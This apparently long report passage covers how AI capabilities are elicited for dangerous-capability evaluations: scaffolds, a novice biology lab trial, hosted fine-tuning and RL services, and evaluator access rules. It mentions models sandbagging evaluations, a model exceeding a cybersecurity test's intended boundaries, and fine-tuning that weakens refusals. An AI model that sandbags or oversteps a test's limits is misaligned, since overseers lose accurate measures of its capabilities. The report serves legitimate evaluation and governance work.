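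Petrov and Volkov take the first contest as evidence for crowdsourcing, because they had expected agents to solve about ten challenges and four agents each solved 19. But one of the four was their own entry, Claude Code (Anthropic's standard programming agent) with a prompt for this kind of contest. An in-house team that tried one more off-the-shelf tool would have got the same score. The contest was also too easy to separate the best agents. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their scaffold and Imperturbable's only 17, yet both agents solved 19 challenges.

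The second contest is a better example. CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent, largely because about two-thirds of the challenges required contact with another machine and Palisade hadn't built its scaffold for that. An evaluator who relied on Palisade's agents alone would have badly underestimated what AI could do. The scaffold doesn't explain the whole gap, since roughly 20 challenges didn't require another machine and Palisade's best agent solved only five.

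Imperturbable's developer said he spent the 17 hours adjusting the prompts to stop the model from guessing the hidden string, make it examine each task before choosing a strategy, and steer it towards tools it could use more easily. Similar bad habits held gpt-oss-120b back even after RL on 264 challenges. A person who reads a few transcripts can sometimes correct such habits in an afternoon, even when a training run has not.

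The contests compared whole agents, so they can't separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. *ReCreate* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison of five programming agents, all using GPT-4o, on 300 software faults. Only 52 were fixed by all five. The best agent missed 37 faults that at least one other agent fixed, and the other four each missed between 65 and 82 such faults. An evaluator with only one scaffold would have attributed many of those failures to the model.

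Security work provides similar evidence. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that models with no special security training could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines when given a purpose-built toolkit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

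Scaffolds may matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the scaffold. The later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a much more elaborate one. Anthropic's own figure was 80.9%. The newer model may need less help, or the tests may have become too easy to show a difference. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) treats the first explanation as a hypothesis to test on general-assistant tasks. It also notes that tuning scaffolds still takes evaluators a lot of time, with METR spending two to three engineer-weeks on just two models in its study of long tasks.

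Skilled teams are also hard to recruit. Petrov and Volkov invited 14 groups to the first contest, including nine start-ups that sell AI security tools, and only two accepted, neither of them a start-up. Another start-up and a few individuals volunteered. In the second contest, CAI was the only outside team. Even winning all the prize money would have paid CAI's developers only about $15 an hour. Open contests are also unsuitable for testing an unreleased model's knowledge of biological weapons, because few of the people who might enter should see the answers.

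### A laboratory trial with novices

Planning an attack on paper leaves out the laboratory work, where previous attackers have often failed. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with that work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

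The trial ran from June to August 2025 and consisted of 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people assessing the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

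The group with models could use the best ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (software that blocks dangerous exchanges) switched off. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. Everyone, including the internet group, had four hours of training in using language models.

The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference between the groups is very uncertain. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

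Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish. At the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Results on individual tasks were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059), and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with models.

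The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance.

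If 20 out of 100 novices would complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that 28 would complete it with a language model. The interval runs from 15, which would mean the language model hinders novices, to 52, which is more than double the number who succeed without it. Under the statistical model, the probability of at least some benefit is 85.5%, but policymakers can't learn from this trial whether the benefit is trivial or large.

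The participants' records suggest why the benefit wasn't larger. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Forty percent of these participants never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching somebody handle cells teaches things that text doesn't. People who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, so more of the same kind of use might not have helped.

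### Ordinary users and the best user

The interval describes uncertainty about an average, and a red team is looking for something else. A trial estimates

average effect = average result with the model − average result without it

while a red team reports the best result that any of its members obtained. Suppose that 75 of the 77 people with models had gained nothing, and that the other two had discovered a way of working that turned certain failure into success. The average effect would be 2.6 percentage points, which a trial of this size couldn't distinguish from chance. A red team would put those two people at the top of its report and teach their method to everybody else.

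Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants were beginners with a short course in prompting, who had no special scaffold or laboratory automation and couldn't study the tasks outside the sessions. A determined group might include one good biologist and one good programmer. The trial also made some things easier than in reality, since it provided a fully equipped laboratory and didn't require participants to acquire materials. Its result could therefore be too low or too high for a real attacker.

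Researchers often call the help that a model gives people *uplift*. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using the word as its main term because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not show, and because different fields use it for different questions. Comparisons between studies also require caution. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the results of red teams and trials depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt, and that people often act on a study without knowing when its assumptions stop holding.

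Repeating the work is rarely practical. Participants in the Boston trial attended an average of 37 sessions, or about 22,600 laboratory hours in total, and the models they used were no longer the newest by the time the paper came out. Red teams require fewer resources but depend on a few experts, whose replacements may have different skills. Ahmad and colleagues expect the shortage of experts to get worse, because judging the answers of a more capable model takes more knowledge. They also mention the psychological strain on people who spend their days thinking like attackers, and the risk that a red team's findings will help somebody do harm.

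### AI agents as elicitors

Some of this work may not need people. Ahmad and colleagues describe red teams that use one model to write prompts and another to grade the responses, with people supplying the first examples. This method mostly finds more cases of a known problem. In 2026, several researchers went further and asked AI agents to build scaffolds to improve another model's performance.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had a *builder* model write a scaffold for a *target* model, usually a weaker one. The target had to answer questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. The builder received 195 questions with answers, 5% of the total, and could test and revise its scaffold on them any number of times. A person then ran the finished version on a hidden test set. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 49% to 91%, without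 any training. The study had 72 runs, three of each set-up, and every choice of builder improved the target's score. Builders that reasoned for longer produced better scaffolds.

Only part of this large gain is elicitation in the usual sense. The builders improved scores mainly by moving work from the target model into ordinary code, recognising the type of question and enforcing the correct answer format. In one of the four sets, they found rules that could determine the answers. A scaffold that computes the answer itself resembles the French dictionary in the prompt, whereas correcting the answer format is straightforward elicitation. An evaluator could estimate how much the scaffold itself contributes by putting a very weak model in it and seeing how much of the score remains.

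The other difficulty in evaluating a frontier model is that there may be no stronger model to build its scaffold. The study is somewhat encouraging, since GPT-5.4-mini was itself one of the builders that improved the score. But weaker targets gained the most, so a frontier model would probably gain less from a scaffold it wrote for itself.

Agents can also help with training. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), a teacher model works out why a student model is failing during RL and writes hints, descriptions of skills or partial solutions for it, revising them at regular intervals. No human designs or reviews this material. This method could help where a model succeeds too rarely for RL to work, though a partial solution may teach the student a new skill rather than elicit one it already has.

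These methods make the search for a good scaffold easier to run and repeat, which would have helped Palisade in its second contest. They need tasks with answers that software can check, so they suit security exercises much better than attack plans or laboratory work. Mouton and colleagues thought any automation of red-teaming was inadequate, because real attackers are creative in unpredictable ways. They wrote this before agents could do much of the work, but none of the newer studies shows an agent judging whether a plan would succeed in the real world.

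Attackers can use the same agents. If a lone terrorist can have one build and test scaffolds overnight, Redwood Research's hundred contractors lose some of their advantage, and the evaluators need agents at least as good as the attacker's to restore it. A model that sandbags on a dangerous task might well write a poor scaffold for it too, so it would be safer to compare its scaffold with one built by another developer's model.

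## What hosted fine-tuning services let an evaluator do

An outside evaluator who wants to train a model as well as prompt it needs either the weights and enough hardware, or a company that will run the training. Several companies sell this service. OpenAI and Google have let customers tune closed models without seeing the weights, Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker trains models whose weights are already public, and Amazon does some of both. The main customers are businesses that want, for example, a model that sorts legal documents their way, so evaluators have to work within rules meant for other purposes.

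### From upload to retest

Suppose an evaluator has 24 demonstrations of solved security exercises and wants to train a closed model on them. OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* advises setting up the tests before training and keeping some examples back for them. The evaluator puts the demonstrations in a text file, one per line, each with a prompt and the response the model should imitate. A response can include tool calls, such as a command to run.

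OpenAI requires at least ten examples and suggests starting with 50, while Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends 100 to 500. An evaluator may need far fewer, since a single demonstration often unlocked the password-locked models on tasks with long answers. To try a single demonstration on OpenAI's service, the evaluator would have to supply nine more examples, perhaps copies of the first.

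The evaluator then uploads the file, picks a base model and starts the job. The provider's software screens the data before training begins. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, stops the job if it detects harmful content above a set severity. It names the kinds of harm it found and charges nothing.

Training takes minutes or hours. In OpenAI's example, training GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, on 1,700 tokens took about 15 minutes. The customer can choose the number of passes through the data, the batch size and a multiplier on the standard learning rate. OpenAI saves a checkpoint (a usable copy of the model) after each pass and keeps the last three. An earlier checkpoint may do better on new exercises if the model has begun to memorise its training examples.

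The provider tests the trained model before the customer can use it. OpenAI checks the model's answers in 13 categories, including violence, hate and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many answers in any one category fail. If the model passes, the customer gets a private name for it or, on Google's service, an endpoint (an address that software can send prompts to).

The evaluator puts that name or address into the scaffold and runs the evaluation again with the same tools and number of attempts. It makes sense to retest the original model at the same time, so that a change in the scaffold doesn't look like an effect of training.

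### Safety checks and dangerous capabilities

These checks cause the most trouble for evaluators of dangerous capabilities. Training examples that show how to break into a computer can look like the material that providers want to keep out. The final check should also block a model that no longer refuses, even though such a model is useful to an evaluator. Providers have good reason to check, because research through hosted services has shown that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. An evaluator can train on harmless substitutes or ask the developer for an exemption, though an official institute is more likely to get one than a small research group.

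The checks are also sometimes wrong. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected clean data without explaining why. Another customer reports in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a model trained on the same data with the same settings passed the checks once and failed them later. A reply said that OpenAI had issued a fix. Two complaints don't show how common such errors are, but an evaluator with two weeks to test a model could lose several days to a single error.

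If a fine-tuning service blocks a job, the evaluator learns nothing about what the model can do. The evaluation report should therefore list the method as not tried rather than as failed.

### Hosted reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a similar job for RL, in which the customer supplies prompts and a *grader* instead of demonstrations. The grader is a rule that OpenAI's software uses to score each answer. It can check for an exact piece of text, which would suit the hidden strings in security exercises, or use another model to give a score between 0 and 1.

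Customers can also combine graders. In OpenAI's example, the model has to say whether a company's security policy meets a requirement and explain why:

reward = 0.5 × verdict + 0.5 × explanation

The verdict scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and another model scores the explanation. The final score is the average of the two, so a correct verdict with an explanation worth 0.5 scores 0.75. An evaluator could give partial credit in the same way. Partial credit made it harder for the models that Jang and colleagues built to resist RL.

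OpenAI suggests starting with a few dozen to a few hundred prompts and accepts up to 50,000. It keeps the three checkpoints with the highest average reward on a validation set. As in the auditing game, choosing checkpoints this way tends to inflate their scores on that set, so the evaluator needs separate exercises for the final test.

OpenAI warns that this training can't help a model that never succeeds at the task. It also advises against tasks on which a model can earn a reward by guessing, so four-option questions like those in WMDP-Bio are a poor fit unless the evaluator removes the options. The grader can score tool calls, but the service seems better suited to questions with a checkable answer than to exercises in which a model runs dozens of commands and reacts to the results.

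OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025. According to OpenAI's *How billing works for the RFT API*, training cost $100 an hour, plus the tokens used by any OpenAI model that graded the outputs. A sample log in the RL guide shows a 20-step job in which one step took about 12 minutes. At that speed, the whole job would take about four hours and cost roughly $400.

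VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* reported a 50% discount for customers who shared their training data with OpenAI to improve future models. An evaluator should turn down the discount, because if a later model trains on the security exercises, the evaluator can no longer use them to test it.

### What the provider decides

The table compares the control that customers have over three services.

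| | OpenAI | Google, for Gemini models | Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | GPT-4.1 models for SFT, o4-mini for RL | Selected Gemini models | More than 20 open-weight models |
| Training method | A few standard methods, including SFT and RL | SFT or RL | Any method the customer can program, but only with LoRA |
| Settings the customer controls for SFT | Passes, batch size, learning-rate multiplier | Passes, adapter size, learning-rate multiplier | The whole training loop |
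| Where the tuned model runs | OpenAI's servers | Google's servers | Tinker or the customer's choice of host |
| Weights the customer can take away | None | None | The trained weights |

A learning-rate multiplier lets the evaluator try higher and lower rates without knowing the actual rate. That is enough for a basic search, but not knowing the actual rate makes a failure harder to compare with published experiments. The evaluator may also not know how much of the model the service trains. Microsoft says it uses LoRA, and Google lets customers choose an adapter size, but METR could only suspect that OpenAI's service had adjusted a small set of parameters in GPT-4.

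SFT could also lower a reasoning model's score on difficult exercises. Google Cloud notes that supervised tuning leaves out the model's thinking process, so the model learns only from finished answers. It may then reason less before answering. An evaluator should compare the tuned model with the original run at its best reasoning setting.

### Writing the training loop on Tinker

Tinker gives customers much more control. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* documentation describes a program that the customer writes and runs on an ordinary computer, while the lab's servers do the heavy computation. The program has four main functions to work with:

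- *sample* generates text from the model.
- *forward_backward* runs training examples through the model and calculates how each trainable weight should change.
- *optim_step* applies those changes.
- *save_state* stores the result.

For SFT, the program repeatedly sends demonstrations to *forward_backward* and then calls *optim_step*. For RL, it calls *sample* to get a command from the model, runs the command on a practice machine, returns the output to the model and repeats this until the attempt ends. It then scores the attempt and uses the score in training. The evaluator controls both the practice machine and the scoring rule, so Tinker suits a long security exercise better than a grader on OpenAI's servers does.

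This freedom also lets customers try new methods, such as *self-distillation fine-tuning*, from researchers at MIT, which uses demonstrations to guide a model's learning from its own responses. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that the method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy at using tools from 42.9% to 70.6%, compared with 63.2% for ordinary SFT. This is one result on a small model, published by a company that sells the service. The method may still interest evaluators, because demonstrations written by people don't always suit the way a model works.

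In December 2025, Thinking Machines Lab ended the waitlist for Tinker, its hosted fine-tuning service, and let customers query a model while it is still training. An evaluator can therefore test the model every few steps and stop a run that is damaging it. Customers can also download the trained weights and run them elsewhere, so someone else can check the result later.

Tinker offers only LoRA, which should be enough for most elicitation, but an adapter may be too small to replace knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes both LoRA and full fine-tuning for models such as Llama 3.1, so an evaluator without suitable hardware could try full fine-tuning on Google Cloud.

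### What a small run costs

Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* listed models from 4 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters in November 2026. The table below applies its standard prices to two examples. In the SFT example, the evaluator trains adapters on 24 demonstrations of 2,000 tokens each, with ten passes through the data. In the RL example, a model makes 16 attempts at each of 264 exercises and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt. OpenAI's security training had 264 challenges, so the example uses the same number.

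| | gpt-oss-120b | Inkling | Kimi-K3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million training tokens | $0.737 | $5.61 | $32 |
| Price per million generated tokens | $0.84 | $4.68 | $25 |
| SFT, one adapter | $0.35 | $2.69 | $15 |
| SFT, 24 adapters with different settings | $8.49 | $65 | $369 |
| RL, one pass through the exercises | $133 | $869 | $4,815 |

These figures leave out testing and the charge for text the model reads. That charge can be large in a security exercise because the model rereads earlier commands and their output at each step. RL usually needs more than one pass, so a serious attempt with Kimi-K3.1-Pro could cost tens of thousands of dollars. With gpt-oss-120b, ten passes would cost about $1,300.

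SFT training is so cheap that the demonstrations will almost always cost more. If a security specialist charges $100 an hour and takes four hours to write each demonstration, 24 of them cost $9,600. An evaluator who has paid for them has little reason to train only one adapter.

### How the closed services narrowed

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded which models seven developers let outsiders train. OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o and reinforcement learning on o4-mini. Google offered supervised fine-tuning on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Anthropic offered it on Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had published the weights of frontier models, so anyone could train them.

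OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month. In April 2026, its public guides still didn't list any model in the GPT-5 family for fine-tuning, although some customers had GPT-5 in a private preview. OpenAI's *Deprecations* then set out how the company would close the service:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could not start one.
- From 2 July, an organisation also had to have used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
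- From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new job.

The July rule hurt evaluators because they tend to fine-tune in bursts when a new model comes out. A group that had last used a tuned model in April could no longer train another.

Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano and the tuned versions of both. Because RL was available only on o4-mini, OpenAI's hosted RL probably ended then, more than two months before the final date for new fine-tuning jobs.

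OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* lists three models that support it, GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, so a customer who tunes one of them on 5 January will have nine days to use it. After that, most evaluators will be unable to rerun a test of the tuned model, although OpenAI says that some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but the guide lists no GPT-6 model for fine-tuning.

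Microsoft's service is separate and may last longer. In April 2026, Microsoft announced RL training for o4-mini from more than 13 of its cloud regions (Microsoft, 2026). This widened access to the service, but the model was already a year old.

Google has been slow to extend fine-tuning to its newer models. In a forum thread from the spring of 2026, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer with a tuned version of Gemini 2.5 Pro found that Google didn't yet offer SFT on any Gemini 3 model. By August, Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as available for RL. Both belong to Google's faster, cheaper lines, so a result from either may understate what a larger Gemini model could do after the same training.

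AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a wider choice of closed models, but most are older or smaller. Its *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists several of Amazon's own Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024 and was the smallest model in its family. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, and an evaluator can learn almost nothing about them by tuning Haiku.

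Most of Amazon's additions in 2026 were open models. In February, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced RL for gpt-oss and Qwen models. In August, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B as the models available for RL. Customers can grade outputs with their own code or with another model. Amazon's separate SageMaker service added 12 open models in March, including gpt-oss-120b, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026).

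Services that fine-tune open models also retire them. By November 2026, Tinker had dropped every Llama model it had offered, including the 70-billion-parameter model that the red team in the auditing game used to make sandbagging models. Retirement is less of a problem when the weights are public, because the evaluator can move the work to another host.

### Whether early access would be expensive

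Evaluators would learn more if they could fine-tune a closed model before its release, but people who work on AI safety disagree about how much this would cost the developer. Those who expect it to be expensive worry mainly about the cost of running the tuned models. Companies often build fine-tuning for customers only around the time of release, so a developer may not have set up LoRA for a new model. Without LoRA, each tuned model is a full copy that needs its own processors. Evaluators could pay for these, but the cost might be more than they can afford.

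Others think the burden on developers would be minor. They argue that a few thousand examples are usually enough for a capability evaluation, and that developers already run many fine-tuning experiments for their own safety research. Even full fine-tuning might take only about ten times as much compute as running the model on the same text, which is very little compared with the compute a developer uses for other work.

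Tinker's prices support the second group's position on training. One pass through 3,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each (6 million tokens in total) costs $192 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the largest model on the list.

Running a full copy of a model that size for two weeks would cost about $47,000 at $2 an hour per processor, nearly 250 times as much as the training pass. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, so just holding them requires 70 processors with 80 GB of memory each. This would be expensive for a small evaluator, but not for a company that can train a frontier model.

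Engineering time is probably the more serious burden. Thinking Machines Lab describes a year of work on Tinker that included special software for LoRA, a system for moving capacity between models and better recovery from faults. Once it had built the service, it could offer several new models on the day they came out. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in July that Inkling was one of them.

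A developer with a working LoRA service could therefore probably give a few evaluators early access at little extra cost. A developer without one would have to divert engineers shortly before a release, when it can least spare them. Cost may not be the main obstacle in either case, since a developer might also refuse because it fears leaks or doesn't want outsiders to train away its safeguards.

### What a hosted result supports

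If a tuned model solves the exercises, that is strong evidence of what the model can do with that training. It also shows what other customers could achieve on the same service with similar data. A failure is weaker evidence, especially on a closed service, because it may only mean that SFT with the provider's settings didn't work, or that the data that passed screening was too mild to help.

An evaluator can't infer much from either result about a newer model that they can't tune. Suppose training raises GPT-4.1 from 5 solved exercises to 15 out of 50, and a GPT-6 model solves 30 without fine-tuning. The evaluator can't assume that fine-tuning would add ten to the newer model's score too. Its developer may already have taught it everything in the demonstrations, or the model may be able to make much better use of them than GPT-4.1 could. Tuning several generations of closed models might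 reveal a trend, but providers offer too few of them for fine-tuning and retire the old ones too soon.

When OpenAI stops customers from fine-tuning its models, both evaluators and potential attackers lose that option. If outsiders can only prompt a GPT-6 model, testing by a skilled red team with good tools may fairly measure what they could do with it. Fine-tuning would still matter if somebody stole the weights, or if the model was sandbagging in a way that prompts didn't reveal.

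An evaluator can also tune the strongest open models. If tuning reveals a dangerous capability, attackers could elicit it too, because they can download the same weights. But failing to find one doesn't show that a more capable closed model lacks it. To test that model, an outside evaluator still depends on prompts, tools and whatever training the developer is willing to do or allow.

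## Published records of evaluator access, time and cost

The developer of a closed model decides whether outsiders can train it, which versions they can test and how long they have. Evaluation reports, contracts and regulations published since 2023 give a partial record of what outside evaluators have received. Their access has improved in several ways, but developers have rarely let them fine-tune an unreleased model.

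### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

In 2023, OpenAI gave a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, early access to several versions of GPT-4. The team, which later became METR, was looking for dangerous abilities such as seeking power. It could prompt the models but not fine-tune them, and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. In a passage that METR later quoted, OpenAI acknowledged that the team would have to test the released version and do its own fine-tuning "before a reliable judgment" of the model's risky capabilities was possible.

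METR has asked people not to call this work an audit. The team had signed a nondisclosure agreement and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the company what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would affect the release.

OpenAI has since dealt with one of the two gaps. It said in the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) lists access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (its unedited written reasoning) and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold. The list doesn't include fine-tuning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve what METR published.

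### Describing access

Until recently, evaluators had no common terms for what they received. A report might say that a developer had given "early access" without making clear whether this meant a chat window for three days or the model's activations for a month. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing three things separately: access to the model, information about it and the time allowed. It combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

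| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the chain of thought and the option of turning safety classifiers off | Grey-box, with fine-tuning on custom data, log-probabilities and control over sampling | White-box, with activations, gradients and fine-tuning with a custom loss function |
| Information | The system prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal test results | Sampling settings, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Contents of the datasets, design of the scaffold, full internal reports and transcripts |
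| Time | At least 20 business days | No change | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Larger jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

Fine-tuning appears at two levels because there are two ways to offer it. With custom data, the evaluator chooses the examples and the developer's software determines how the model learns from them. A *loss function* is the formula that training tries to minimise, and an evaluator who can write one also controls what counts as an error. For example, the evaluator could use

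loss = error on the demonstrations + λ × change in answers to ordinary questions

where a larger λ puts more weight on leaving the rest of the model alone. This might prevent some of the damage that Hossain and colleagues saw after tampering. For most elicitation, though, a few dozen demonstrations and the standard loss are a reasonable start, so AL2 would already let an evaluator do most of what the password experiments found useful.

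The log-probabilities at AL2 show the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who sees only its answers would need about 900 of them to estimate that rate to within three percentage points. If the model answers without reasoning first, an evaluator with log-probabilities can read the rate from a single response.

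Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers, partly because OpenAI had already let people fine-tune its models on their own data. OpenAI offered this as a commercial service for released models and is now closing it. The service shows that a developer can offer fine-tuning securely, but not that developers are used to giving it to evaluators before a release. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

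### How much evaluators can do in a week

Outside evaluators have had little time as well as limited access. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and add in a footnote that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with the later model. They found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

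With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or rerun tests that went wrong. They can try known jailbreaks and run public benchmarks. The team that spent about 500 hours on its scaffold for Palisade's contests would have needed three people working full-time to finish it in 20 business days, or twelve or thirteen to finish it in a week. The developer who spent 17 hours could have done the work alone in either period.

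Fine-tuning can fit into a short access window because much of the work can be done beforehand. One specialist would need 12 working days to write 24 demonstrations at four hours each, but doesn't need access to the model to write them. An evaluator who starts with the demonstrations and a working test could train several adapters in the first two days, and would then have three days to examine the failures and try again, unless a rejected upload took up that time.

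More access doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of time. Log-probabilities let evaluators skip some repeated testing, but evaluators need more time to use activations or a long file of internal results, which they may not finish reading in a week.

METR had longer for a pilot study of AI agents that developers use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a four-week assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Four weeks roughly matches the 20 business days in AL1, but METR had to divide the time among four companies, and it was studying the risk that the agents might act against their developers' intentions, not the limit of their capabilities.

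### What the European code requires

The figure of 20 business days comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They may also comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules, for example by requesting access to a model, since 2 August 2026.

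The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines model elicitation as technical work to systematically enhance a model so that evaluators can accurately measure the full range of capabilities it is likely to attain. Its definition of deception covers sandbagging, in which a model detects an evaluation and underperforms. Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and match what potential misusers could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists fine-tuning among the code's examples of elicitation, along with prompts, tools, scaffolds and more test-time compute.

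Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an existing one or they can't find any evaluators after a reasonable effort. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators should get adequate access, which could include activations, gradients, logits (the scores behind the log-probabilities), chains of thought and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that the code calls for adequate staffing and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods.

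"Adequate" and "appropriate" leave much undecided, including whether an evaluator should expect fine-tuning access. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means the methods that providers accept as the best available. If every large developer gives outsiders a week of prompting, a developer could argue that this is accepted practice, and a regulator could reply that nobody believes it is the best way to assess the risk.

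Charnock and colleagues match AL1, AL2 and AL3 to the three standards in the definition, but they present this as their own reading and warn that meeting one of the first two standards may not be enough to comply. The code also doesn't specify who should do the fine-tuning, so a developer might fine-tune the model in-house, as part of its own elicitation, and let outsiders test only the original. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has drafted a standard for outside evaluations, recommends letting evaluators fine-tune any model that customers can fine-tune. That recommendation will cover fewer closed models as developers stop offering fine-tuning to customers.

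The code is more precise about security, describing outside hackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. A similar description of the people who might misuse a model would make it much easier to judge whether an evaluator's elicitation matched theirs.

Illinois has passed a law with a firmer requirement to hire outsiders. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But these are compliance audits, which check whether a company has followed the rules, and an auditor could complete one without trying to elicit a model's capabilities.

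### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about leaks. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out parts of a closed model's architecture, such as its width, and someone with access to activations and gradients might reconstruct some of the weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite an estimate that better designs and training methods halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. A rival that learned of one of these improvements early could save a lot of money. An evaluator that works for several developers might also accidentally pass information from one to another.

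If an evaluator discovers which fine-tuning examples bring out a dangerous ability, both the examples and the trained model become hazardous and need to be kept secret. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version of the model to plan a cyberattack.

Accidents can happen even when evaluators are honest. Some cybersecurity tests use models with lowered safeguards, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model went beyond the test's intended boundaries. Better elicitation makes such incidents more dangerous, so the evaluator also needs better containment.

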